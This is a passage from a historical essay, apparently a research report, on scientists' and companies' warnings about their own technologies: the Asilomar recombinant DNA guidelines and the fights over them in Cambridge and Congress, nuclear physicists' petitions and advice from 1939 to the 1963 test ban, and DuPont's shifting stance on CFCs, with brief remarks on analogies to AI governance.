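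NIH (1976) announced that the guidelines covered its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. A scientist who ignored them risked losing funding, which was a serious threat because the NIH, by Baltimore's estimate, supplied more than 90% of the money for such research. Other federal agencies later agreed to require the same of the researchers they funded, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). The biologists' warning therefore produced a binding rule, by the definition used here.

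Private companies that took no federal money were free to ignore the guidelines. Accounts differ on how much this mattered. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that the Food and Drug Administration and other agencies used their powers to make private laboratories comply. Fredrickson, writing soon after the events, says only that the government had begun to explore this as an alternative to legislation. Berg told Grace that companies followed the guidelines more faithfully than almost any university, because the neighbours would have closed down a plant known to evade them.

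Enforcement inside universities wasn't perfect either. *Red Tape and DNA*, Chira's 1978 article in Harvard's student newspaper, describes the case of Charles Thomas, a Harvard researcher accused of doing experiments that needed a more secure laboratory. Harvard filed a report only after a local citizen complained to the NIH. The investigations found that Thomas had essentially followed the guidelines but didn't have NIH approval for the experiments.

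### The dispute in Cambridge

Newspapers paid little attention to gene splicing before Asilomar. Afterwards they ran alarming headlines, and two months later Senator Edward Kennedy held a first hearing, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar "were making public policy" and "were making it in private", according to Spivak, Cohen and Adashi's *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (2017).

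The argument was fiercest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a secure laboratory for genetic research. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, already disliked the university and warned the press about Frankenstein. The city council held its first hearing on the day the NIH issued its guidelines. Singer came to defend them, and the hearing lasted until one in the morning. Two weeks later the council voted for a three-month moratorium, which it later extended.

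It also appointed a review board of eight residents, including a nun, an engineer and a community activist. Over several months they visited laboratories, listened to more than 100 hours of testimony and staged a debate between Baltimore and George Wald, a Nobel laureate at Harvard who opposed the research. The board recommended allowing the work under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's. In February 1977 the council passed these rules as an ordinance, against Vellucci's wishes.

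Many Harvard biologists resented the delay. Workers in one laboratory said they could have pursued a discovery that researchers at the University of California made in the spring of 1977. But the board's decision should have reassured them, because lay people who spent months on the subject reached nearly the same conclusion as the experts.

Maryland and New York also passed laws, as did towns including Berkeley, Princeton and Amherst. The common claim that the recombinant DNA affair ended without legislation is therefore true only of Congress. The biologists' warning probably contributed to these laws, because it had made the danger credible, but hardly any of the people who gave the warning had asked for them.

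### The federal bills

Congress had its own reasons to act, since the NIH guidelines didn't cover industry and the growing number of local rules might conflict. Histories put the number of separate bills at 12, 14 or 16, depending on the period covered and what counts as a duplicate. Representative Richard Ottinger's bill proposed fines of up to $50,000 and imprisonment for breaking the guidelines. Kennedy's would have created an 11-member national commission, with a majority of non-biologists, to license laboratories. It would also have provided for inspectors and fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to "The Scientists' Faustian Bargain", a hostile article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

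At first, many researchers wanted legislation. In the spring of 1977 they urged Congress to set uniform national rules for universities and industry, as Fields reported in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*. Most of all, they wanted federal law to override local rules, so that other towns couldn't do what Cambridge had done. The Carter administration's bill started from a similar idea, but Kennedy, who introduced it, rewrote it to create the commission and to let local governments keep stricter rules.

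The scientists' response was well organised. The NIH had already invited leading scientists to read parts of the proposed legislation, including the penalties. Harvard and two other universities formed a group called Friends of DNA, which hired a lobbyist and sent a monthly newsletter to about 75 universities. By Chira's account, Harvard withdrew its support from a House bill when an amendment weakened the preemption clause, and a committee chairman then asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a replacement. Congressional staff described the university's lobbying as arrogant and aggressive, but Harvard's administrators denied that it was unusually so.

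Some of the first scientists to sound the alarm later worked hard to head off Kennedy's strictest provisions, an irony Sullivan noted in *Legislative the Laboratories*. Berg told Congress that proposals to control the content and methods of research would stifle creativity and discourage young scientists. He also wrote to a legislator about a California bill that would have made permanent a set of rules at least as strict as the NIH's, saying, "I am unalterably opposed to [the bill's] intent."

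None of the federal bills became law. Kennedy withdrew support for the Senate bill in 1978, and interest in the subject faded.

### Why the bills failed

The scientists' lobbying is an obvious explanation, and Distillations gives it much of the credit for Kennedy's retreat. Fredrickson also says that Congress became less enthusiastic after scientists and their organisations appealed to it. The White House wanted some kind of bill, and in the lobbying battles that Baumgartner and colleagues studied two decades later, the side defending existing policy usually lost when the administration was against it. The opposition to a bill must therefore have been fairly strong.

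But divisions in Congress over preemption helped the scientists. Kennedy's allies and Harvard's each preferred no bill to one that gave way on this point. The evidence had also changed. In June 1977 a workshop at Falmouth, Massachusetts, concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. By early 1978 Berg could point to more than 250 studies using recombinant DNA with no sign of harm.

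Berg later gave a more cynical explanation in an interview that Grace quotes, saying that money "obliterated the concerns." He was referring to Genentech, which Boyer started in 1976 to exploit the technique, and to its first sale of shares. The dates only partly support this. Genentech first sold shares in October 1980, about two years after the bills had died. The prospect of profit could have mattered earlier, since Genentech announced in September 1978 that it had made human insulin in the laboratory. Even that came late in the fight, though Spivak and colleagues also think that the technology's evident promise may have outweighed the ethical worries.

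### Looser rules

While the bills were pending, the NIH was revising its guidelines, and critics suspected a connection. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, said that "there's only one way these restrictions are going, and that's down." King believed Fredrickson wanted weaker rules in place before Congress could make the old ones law. An NIH spokesman replied that work on the revision had begun before anyone drafted those bills.

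The revised guidelines took effect in January 1979. They exempted many experiments, lowered the containment levels for others and gave universities more responsibility. As a concession to the critics, Joseph Califano, the cabinet secretary above Fredrickson, took over the appointment of the advisory committee and added members from outside science. Fredrickson accepted this reluctantly but later supported it. In January 1980 the NIH moved nearly all experiments to the lowest containment level.

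The guidelines later stopped being much of a burden, but it is less clear whether they remained mandatory. Distillations says that they became "nonmandatory" in 1981, while Fredrickson wrote in 1991 that they still governed public and private research in the United States. The National Library of Medicine also describes them as still in force.

Baltimore thinks the guidelines could be relaxed gradually because they weren't law and scientists were the judges. This was an advantage because the danger turned out to be imaginary. But if the danger had been real, the same arrangement would have made it easy to relax the rules too soon, since the judges wanted to do the experiments.

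### Self-government or control?

Defenders of Asilomar regard it as self-regulation that worked. Scientists noticed a possible danger, stopped, wrote rules and followed them, and changed them as they learned more. Grace largely agrees that the scientists' actions achieved their immediate aims, and adds that they taught basic laboratory safety to biochemists who had been handling microbes carelessly. Grace was writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation that wanted to know whether Asilomar was a useful precedent. We can't know whether the guidelines would have prevented a disaster, because there doesn't seem to have been one to prevent.

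Krimsky and other scholars of science, including Susan Wright, Benjamin Hurlbut and Sheila Jasanoff, are much more critical. They argue, in different ways, that scientists kept control by treating a social question as a technical question about containment. In the passages that Grace quotes, Krimsky points out that most of the participants at Asilomar came from fields that would benefit from the research, that the health sciences had little representation, and that environmental groups had none. Krimsky thinks the organisers' main concern was to avoid "losing control of the issues", which a wider invitation would have risked.

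The participants' own words give this criticism some support. Brenner repeatedly warned the meeting that if scientists did nothing, the government would interfere and might legislate. Berg told Grace that the threat of badly designed regulation was part of the motivation. Boyer, who had signed the Berg letter, said later that the meeting looked like an attempt to avoid government regulation and seemed "self-serving". When members of the bacteria working group asked the organisers to publish their full report, the organisers, who evidently cared about appearing united, refused because it might look like a minority view.

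Some scientists opposed a law before the Falmouth workshop in 1977, so the new evidence of safety from around that time doesn't explain their opposition. At Asilomar, Joshua Lederberg, a Nobel laureate, worried aloud about the recommendations "crystallizing into legislation". Singer wrote in 1976 that "we are all trying to stop any interest in legislation", because a law would be inflexible. So at least some of the leading scientists objected to a statute while they still took the danger seriously.

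The Berg letter's signers most likely sincerely wanted rules that would bind them, but wanted scientists to write the rules and an agency they trusted to apply them. They gave up experiments they wanted to do, while competing with other scientists to make discoveries, and asked their own funder to write rules for them. If they had only wanted to look responsible, they could have asked for much less, as Singer and Söll's letter had.

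The critics are right that the public had almost no part in the early decisions, but it is unclear whether including it would have produced different safety rules. The closest test is the Cambridge board, which included a nun and an activist, and it changed little. The public might have had more effect on the agenda, by raising the questions about human genetic engineering and commercial use that the organisers had set aside, or by asking whether the work should happen at all.

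The scientists brought about the NIH guidelines, but they also helped prevent a federal law that would have covered industry and carried stronger penalties. Congress would probably not have been considering such a law in 1977 if the scientists had not issued their warning in 1974.

Berg was later proud of Asilomar but also had criticisms of it. "We bungled things," Berg said. "But we built some sort of edifice." In 2008 Berg concluded that publicly funded scientists should look for common ground with the wider public as early as possible, because it would be too late once company scientists dominated a field. That view is closer to the critics' position than anything the organisers did in 1975. Berg also doubted that the model would work for disputes about ethics or religion, such as the one over embryonic stem cells.

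### Later warnings from biologists

"Asilomar" now also names a way of making decisions. AI researchers met at Asilomar in 2017 to draw up a set of principles, and biologists have tried at least twice to repeat the original meeting's success.

The first attempt concerned heritable gene editing, which makes changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants inherit. An international summit discussed it in December 2015, with a smaller proportion of scientists than at Asilomar and more representatives of the public. Baltimore calls this a start towards a better process. Fifteen days after the summit's statement, President Obama signed a spending law that stopped the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to edit embryos in this way. The provision followed so quickly that the summit is unlikely to have caused it, and Spivak and colleagues complain that Congress cut the discussion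 short. Congress renewed the ban the following year.

The American ban didn't bind anyone abroad. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos. The following March, 18 scientists and ethicists from seven countries, including Berg, called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on such births. They asked governments to make voluntary commitments, which would be weaker than a treaty but would go further than scientists policing themselves.

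A more recent warning concerns mirror bacteria, which would be built from mirror images of the molecules that known organisms use. The immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had been working towards such organisms, asked in *Science* that researchers not create them and that funders not pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe. This request has no planned end, whereas the Berg letter asked for a pause until scientists could assess the hazards or contain them.

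Containment was also a problem for the fiftieth-anniversary meeting that Rice University, Stanford University and the Science History Institute organised in 2025. *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment*, by an organiser of one of the meeting's five themes, notes that the 1975 approach more or less equated safety with keeping organisms inside the laboratory. That approach gives little guidance on engineered crops and other organisms made for release.

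## When did governments act on nuclear physicists' warnings?

Between 1939 and 1963, governments acted on some of the nuclear physicists' warnings and ignored others that were just as urgent. Unlike the biologists who warned about recombinant DNA, most of the physicists who worried about atomic bombs during the Second World War could not publish letters or argue in front of journalists. They worked for the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and the army limited whom they could talk to. After the war they could campaign in public, and some became official advisers.

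### A letter to Roosevelt, 1939

Late in 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. Szilard, who had left Germany when Hitler came to power, had already thought of the chain reaction, in which each splitting atom sets off others. A fast enough chain reaction would make a bomb, and Szilard feared Germany would build one.

Szilard first tried self-regulation by asking other physicists to keep their fission results secret, but a French group published anyway. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports Katja Grace's judgement that the secrecy campaign had limited or ambiguous success at best, though it probably contributed to later censorship.

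Szilard then drafted a letter to President Roosevelt for Albert Einstein to sign. Einstein helped revise it and dated it 2 August 1939. He warned that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines. He suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone to keep in touch with the physicists, secure a supply of uranium ore, and find money for experiments, partly from private donors, but he did not ask for a weapons programme.

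Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised Roosevelt, delivered the letter. Worried that the president might overlook it, Sachs waited for a meeting on 11 October and read it to him in person, according to the Library of Congress (2020). Roosevelt replied eight days later that he had convened a board to investigate (*President Roosevelt’s response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939). The government gave the research $6,000, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2005). The physicists were planning a large experiment that required about $100,000 worth of uranium oxide alone.

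Roosevelt's reply is good evidence that the letter led to the board, but the letter's role in the Manhattan Project is less clear. Serious development began only in 1941, after the MAUD Committee, a group of scientists advising the British government, concluded that a bomb was feasible. The Nuclear Museum calls the letter vital but acknowledges the British report's influence. Without the letter, the British findings would probably still have reached Washington, but there might have been less American research for them to speed up if the board had not existed.

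The warning made the danger worse in one respect, because it helped start the only programme that produced a bomb during the war. Germany's programme never came close. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* quotes Einstein as saying later that he "would have never lifted a finger" if he had known the German programme would fail.

### Trying to stop a surprise attack, 1944 and 1945

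By 1944 many of the physicists were less afraid of a German bomb than of an arms race after the war. Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, met both Roosevelt and Winston Churchill and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before it became a source of suspicion. Roosevelt listened sympathetically. Churchill was furious and suggested that Bohr ought to be confined (Mian, Prager and von Hippel, 2021). That September the two leaders signed a note rejecting Bohr's proposal.

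Szilard also tried to reach the president. According to Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb*, Einstein wrote to Roosevelt again in the spring of 1945, asking him to see Szilard. Roosevelt died on 12 April with the letter unopened on his desk. Szilard then got an appointment with James Byrnes, whom President Truman was about to make secretary of state. Byrnes thought having the bomb would make the Russians easier to manage in eastern Europe, and he refused to pass on Szilard's memorandum.

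Scientists' advice was supposed to go through the Interim Committee, which Secretary of War Henry Stimson set up that spring to advise on atomic energy. Its members included Byrnes, two other officials and three scientists who ran wartime research. The physicists J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton served as its Scientific Panel. Compton also directed the project's laboratory in Chicago, where Szilard worked. Executives from DuPont and three other companies in the project met the committee directly, but the Chicago scientists had to rely on the panel to speak for them.

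On 1 June the committee agreed to recommend using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Compton told the Chicago staff about the committee around this time, though accounts differ on whether he told them its decision. The staff set up several groups to study the future of atomic energy. One, led by the physicist James Franck, finished its report on 11 June.

In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) argued that a surprise atomic attack on Japan would be a mistake whether or not international control of atomic weapons was possible. If it was possible, the attack would destroy the trust that control depended on. They suggested first demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States might then use it on Japan if Japan refused an ultimatum and the other countries agreed. If control was impossible,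 an early attack would start the arms race sooner, when the United States would do better to delay it and build up a stockpile. They estimated that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June. An aide told him, falsely, that Stimson was away, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). Compton attached a note wrongly complaining that the group had ignored the lives the bomb might save. Franck and his colleagues had argued that a loss of trust abroad might outweigh the saving of American lives.

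Four days later the Scientific Panel rejected a demonstration. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) wrote that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They acknowledged that their colleagues were divided, and claimed no special competence in political or military questions. But they recommended telling Russia, France and China about the bomb before using it. Even this advice had little effect, since Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force.

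### How many scientists signed the petition?

Szilard's first version of the petition, from early July, asked Truman to rule out using atomic bombs in the current phase of the war. It got 59 signatures in Chicago. Szilard then rewrote it to broaden support, adding the condition about surrender terms.

More people signed than the 70 listed on the final Chicago version. Howard Gest, a chemist who had signed at the project's laboratory in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, went through the archives decades later. In *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, he counted about 152 signers of three petitions: 18 of an intermediate version, 67 of the final Chicago version and at least 67 of an Oak Ridge version. The Oak Ridge version was a separate text that asked for a demonstration.

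More people might have signed the petition if they'd had the chance. The army stopped it at Oak Ridge. At Los Alamos, where other scientists were building the bomb, Oppenheimer persuaded Edward Teller not to circulate it. Secrecy also meant that many employees didn't know they were making a bomb, as the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) points out.

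The government also had a poll of the Chicago scientists, but its results depended on how the answers were grouped. About 15% wanted to use the bomb in whatever way was militarily most effective, and 46% wanted a military demonstration in Japan followed by another chance to surrender. Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who handled the petition for the army, added these together and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb in a military setting. But *U.S. News and World Report* counted the same 46% among the 72% who wanted a demonstration first, in Japan or America.

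### Why Truman didn't see it

Szilard gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Nichols forwarded it on 25 July, the day the army sent the order to bomb Japan. He recommended passing the papers on to the president, but claimed that on the whole they supported the existing plans. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, didn't deliver them to Stimson's office until 1 August, five days before the attack on Hiroshima.

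In a memorandum of May 1946, which Gest reproduces, an army captain named R. Gordon Arneson gave three reasons for stopping the petition there: the proper authorities had already settled the question, the scientists had been able to express their views through the panel, and the president was abroad. Some accounts add that Stimson was abroad too, but Gest at one point says Stimson returned on 30 July, so his absence may not have been a reason.

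Truman would probably have made the same decision if he had read the petition, so Groves probably didn't change the outcome. Ralph Bard, the under secretary of the navy and a member of the Interim Committee, objected to an attack without warning and told Truman in person that an invasion of Japan would be unnecessary, but the plan didn't change. Truman later told an adviser that he had considered a demonstration and decided it wouldn't be enough. Szilard had not expected the petition to change events and mainly wanted the scientists' objections on record.

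Historians still disagree about why the United States used the bomb. Stimson said it saved lives by shocking Japan into surrender, while Gar Alperovitz argued that the main purpose was to gain an advantage over the Soviet Union. Barton Bernstein emphasises the project's momentum, which was too strong to reverse by 1945. If any of these accounts is right, the scientists were asking the government to give up something it badly wanted.

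The signers also took a risk by petitioning. While the petition was still circulating, Groves wrote to Churchill's science adviser looking for evidence against Szilard, as *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard* documents. Most of the signers did not continue in weapons work after the war, some because they couldn't get security clearances and others because they objected to the work. The petition is hard to explain as an attempt to protect their reputations, since they had little to gain from it and couldn't make it public, and the government kept it secret until 1958.

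### The fight over the May-Johnson bill

At the War Department's request, the scientists' new associations said little in public for two months after Hiroshima. On 3 October 1945, Truman called for quick passage of the May-Johnson bill, which grew out of an Interim Committee draft. The bill would have given a new commission sweeping powers over atomic research and set heavy penalties for breaches of secrecy. Many scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge feared that it would make the army's wartime control permanent.

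Groves testified for the bill, as did Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed wartime research. Oppenheimer, Fermi and Lawrence found it acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings, according to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The opposition came mostly from younger scientists. Only six of the 23 delegates at their Washington office in November were 35 or older, according to Drueding's *The Natural Business of a Scientist* (2004).

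The scientists turned out to be good at politics. By the end of October, they had formed a national federation with members from every major Manhattan Project laboratory. They visited members of Congress, gave lectures and interviews, and spoke on the radio. In Chicago they got the law professor Edward Levi to criticise the bill. TIME's *The Atomic Age* reported that the House Military Affairs Committee received so many protests that it began to rewrite the bill. Truman withdrew his support, and on 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative.

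*US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, says McMahon's first draft of the act represented the Manhattan Project scientists' views. The draft gave control of atomic energy to a civilian commission and encouraged the exchange of scientific information. Groves objected to its weak security and to civilian custody of the weapons. The Senate passed an amended version on 1 June 1946, the House passed it on 20 July, and Truman signed it on 1 August.

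The replacement of the May-Johnson bill is the strongest evidence in the nuclear case that builders' warnings changed a binding rule. Scientists objected to the bill early, and the government dropped it for one closer to what they wanted. It helped that Congress had to pass something, because nobody defended the wartime arrangement as a permanent system. Some of Truman's advisers also disliked the bill because it gave the president too little control over the commission.

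The scientists' victory also depended partly on how they described the choice. They presented it as civilian against military control, but *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946* notes that the May-Johnson bill provided for civilian control too. They campaigned because they feared an arms race, but also because they wanted the army to stop telling them what they could publish.

The scientists lost most of the argument over secrecy. In February 1946, news of a Soviet spy ring in Canada made free exchange of information look dangerous, and opponents portrayed scientists who resisted changes to the bill as possible spies. The final law restricted information about atomic weapons even when researchers discovered it without government help. The most serious violations were punishable by death. Congress also added a committee of military officers to advise the commission.

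### International control

The scientists cared even more about international control of atomic energy. According to *A peril and a hope* (Smith, 1965), the standard history of their movement, they mainly argued that America couldn't keep a monopoly, that there was no defence against the bomb, and that an arms race would probably destroy civilisation. They lobbied the public and advised policy groups.

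The physicists did get a detailed proposal on to the agenda. In 1946 a group that included Oppenheimer drafted a plan for an international body that would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities. The American financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. The Soviet Union rejected it, and the negotiations failed. Hatz's review lists the growing Cold War, excessive secrecy, domestic politics and countries' unwillingness to give up sovereignty among the reasons. According to one study in the review, the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent.

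American scientists could fill lecture halls at home but had no influence over Stalin. American officials also did not want to give up their bombs before controls were in place. By 1950, Drueding writes, a lack of money and accusations of disloyalty had essentially shut down the scientists' movement.

### The hydrogen bomb

The 1946 law gave physicists an official role in nuclear policy by creating a General Advisory Committee of scientists and engineers to advise the new Atomic Energy Commission. Oppenheimer chaired the committee. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, the commission asked the committee whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. This weapon would use an atomic bomb to set off the fusion of heavy hydrogen, and could be hundreds of times more powerful than an atomic bomb alone.

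On 30 October, the General Advisory Committee (1949) advised against an all-out effort to develop a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present opposed the effort, although they gave it a better than even chance of producing a weapon within five years. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and Conant, said the United States should never make a hydrogen bomb. They argued that it might become a weapon of genocide and that American atomic bombs would be enough to answer a Soviet hydrogen bomb. The other two, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted American restraint to depend on the Soviet response. They proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop the weapon, and thought existing instruments could probably detect a test.

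The committee was not against nuclear weapons in general. In the same report, it recommended more work on battlefield atomic weapons and on ways to produce more bomb material. Oppenheimer and Fermi had also supported using the bomb in 1945, which made it harder to dismiss them as pacifists.

Most of the commissioners agreed with the committee but told Truman that they could not settle the question themselves. On 31 January 1950, three months after the committee's report, Truman announced that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, recalled that the final meeting took about seven minutes and that Truman mainly wanted to know whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb.

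The Soviet test explains much of the decision to pursue the hydrogen bomb. *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* places that decision in the context of other alarming events, including the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia, the blockade of Berlin and the communist advance in China. The military leadership wanted the weapon, as did McMahon, the senator who had sponsored the scientists' bill in 1946 and now led the congressional committee on atomic energy. Teller and Lawrence also lobbied for it, so politicians who wanted the bomb could cite eminent physicists too.

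Secrecy prevented the committee from appealing to the public, and its report stayed classified for more than two decades. The government later used Oppenheimer's advice against him. At a 1954 hearing, a government lawyer questioned him closely about the sentence "We believe a super bomb should never be produced". He lost his security clearance that year.

### From the Russell-Einstein Manifesto to the test ban

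The hydrogen bomb did eventually lead to a treaty, mainly because of fallout, the radioactive dust from the explosion. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a bomb in the Pacific that officials expected to yield four to six megatons. It yielded about fourteen, according to a newspaper estimate in a Future of Life Institute chronicle. The fallout contaminated inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died.

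In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Einstein had signed shortly before dying. Most of its eleven signers were Nobel laureates, but only a few had worked on nuclear weapons, among them Joseph Rotblat, who had left the Manhattan Project in 1944 when it became clear that Germany wasn't close to a bomb. The signers asked governments to recognise that war could no longer serve their purposes and to settle disputes peacefully, which no legislature could have turned into a rule.

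In January 1958 the chemist Linus Pauling gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists for an international agreement to stop testing nuclear bombs. Pauling had turned down a job on the Manhattan Project, and many of the signers had nothing to do with weapons, so the warning came largely from outsiders. The petition helped to publicise the dangers of fallout, but groups of ordinary citizens were also campaigning for a test ban.

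Builders had more direct influence as government advisers. Rabi urged President Eisenhower in 1957 to consider stopping nuclear tests, and a panel under Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, studied how to detect secret tests. In the summer of 1958, experts from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva and agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing while they negotiated. The moratorium lasted until the Soviet Union broke it in September 1961.

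Scientists also met informally at the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where Rotblat and others held the first one in 1957. Their influence is hard to measure, but one proposal can be traced. In September 1962, American and Soviet participants suggested placing sealed earthquake detectors on each other's territory to record underground explosions. Three months later the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took up the idea in a letter to President Kennedy. He also offered two or three inspections a year, but Kennedy wanted more and they couldn't agree.

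In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that avoided the dispute over inspections. It banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which each side could detect without inspectors, but allowed them underground. The treaty was binding and dealt with fallout, but not with the arms race. The United States conducted more tests after the treaty than before it.

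The Arms Control Association's *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too* presents limits on nuclear testing as a leading example of physicists' influence. Scientists measured radioactive strontium in milk and children's teeth, and without such measurements the public would have had much less reason to protest. They also worked out what monitoring could detect. But this work doesn't explain the timing of the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, since most of the science was available by 1960 and the treaty came only after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened Kennedy and Khrushchev. Scientists probably made a treaty possible, and the crisis probably made both leaders want one badly enough to accept a partial ban.

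### Did a bill and allies in Congress make the difference?

One explanation is that the physicists succeeded when they had a concrete bill and allies in Congress, and failed when they opposed a military decision already under way. This fits the McMahon bill and the petition of 1945 well, but not the hydrogen bomb, because Truman had not yet decided when the committee gave its advice. The committee lost even though it had an official channel to the government and the support of a majority of the commissioners. The letter of 1939 and the test ban also fit poorly, because both began with a president and neither depended on a bill.

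A specific proposal wasn't enough to make governments act. The very detailed plan for international control was never adopted, although the US government had acted on Einstein's fairly loose letter. Agreement among the builders didn't decide the outcome either. They were divided in 1946, when the plan stalled, and again in 1963, when the test ban was ratified even though Teller testified against it.

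A better explanation seems to be that the physicists were most persuasive when their request didn't require the government to accept a military disadvantage. Roosevelt could act on Einstein's letter by spending $6,000 to keep up with Germany. The 1946 law put civilians in charge of atomic weapons but didn't stop anyone from making them, and the test ban left both sides free to develop new bombs underground. By contrast, in the petition and the advice of 1949, physicists asked the United States to hold back a weapon with no guarantee that its enemies would do the same. This explanation is also a guess made after the fact, from a handful of famous cases that mostly concern one country.

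### How far the nuclear analogy goes

Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI and found that researchers use this history to borrow ideas about strategy, to learn from failures such as the Baruch Plan, and to make ambitious proposals easier to discuss. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be very similar.

Nuclear weapons and AI differ in ways that matter for warnings. Nuclear weapons have few uses and require scarce materials that inspectors can track, while AI is software with uses throughout the economy. Hatz also notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima to produce agreement about the danger. The American government employed the bomb's builders, or paid the companies that did. Truman could have stopped the hydrogen bomb by refusing to pay for it, but private companies develop most advanced AI with their own money and sell it to the public.

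## Why did DuPont and other CFC makers come to support limits?

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs and could have stopped at any time, whereas the nuclear physicists could only ask their governments to hold back. In 1975 it promised to stop making CFCs if they turned out to be dangerous. It then fought regulation for a decade, supported international limits, and later told the US Senate that it saw no need for large cuts. In 1988 it announced that it would end production.

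CFCs don't burn, aren't poisonous and react with almost nothing, which made them useful in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam, and for cleaning electronics. Their stability also lets them drift up into the stratosphere over many years. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which turns ozone into ordinary oxygen. The chlorine survives the reaction, so one atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules. Stratospheric ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, so losing it means more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

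### The promise of 1975

DuPont was already interested in where CFCs went before anyone claimed they were harmful. In 1972 it invited other manufacturers to study the environmental effects of CFCs, and 19 companies set up a joint research programme, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland published the theory that CFCs destroy ozone.

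In a *New York Times* advertisement on 30 June 1975, DuPont promised that if "reputable evidence" showed that some CFCs caused a health hazard by depleting ozone, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds." The company didn't explain what evidence would be reputable or who would judge it. Two weeks later, in a trade magazine, its chairman called the theory that CFCs deplete ozone "a science fiction tale". *Du Pont*, a hostile case study by Greenpeace, quotes both statements.

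Meanwhile, DuPont asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for more research. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the company warned that industries connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed over 200,000 people.

Richard Ward, a DuPont chemist, set out the industry's case to cosmetics makers in *The Future of Fluorocarbons* in 1976. He said the industry opposed state bills but supported a federal bill that would require an agency to find probable harm before restricting CFCs. Ward estimated that if regulators waited for research until 1978, worldwide CFC use over that period would destroy at most an extra 0.5% of the ozone layer. American spray cans alone would destroy just over 0.1%, which would expose people to about as much extra ultraviolet as moving eight miles south. If the theory's numbers were right, this was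 a fair argument for one short delay, but a much worse one for repeated delays, because CFCs last for decades and the losses add up.

In June 1975 Johnson Wax announced that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other large companies followed, and in 1978 the American government banned most of the remaining aerosol uses. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that DuPont and other American makers lost 20% of the global market as a result. Most European governments refused to follow, so European makers went on selling CFCs for spray cans. DuPont had learned that an American rule could reduce its sales without restricting its foreign competitors.

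### The Alliance and the abandoned substitutes

In November 1979 the National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy 16.5% of the ozone layer, and in April 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced plans to freeze production, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. DuPont responded by helping to organise the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a lobbying group of companies that made or used CFCs.

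The country's leading scientific body had predicted a large loss, which was arguably reputable evidence, but DuPont was by then arguing that nobody had ever detected any ozone depletion. In effect, the company had decided that its promise would apply only once somebody had measured a loss. Because CFCs take years to reach the stratosphere and decades to leave it, waiting for that measurement meant that a good deal more damage would be unavoidable.

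The Alliance soon had little to do. Ronald Reagan's administration, which took office in 1981, disliked new regulation, and the public had lost interest once CFCs were gone from American spray cans. The Academy also cut its estimate of ozone loss to between 2% and 4%, which makes DuPont's scepticism in these years more reasonable than it looks in hindsight.

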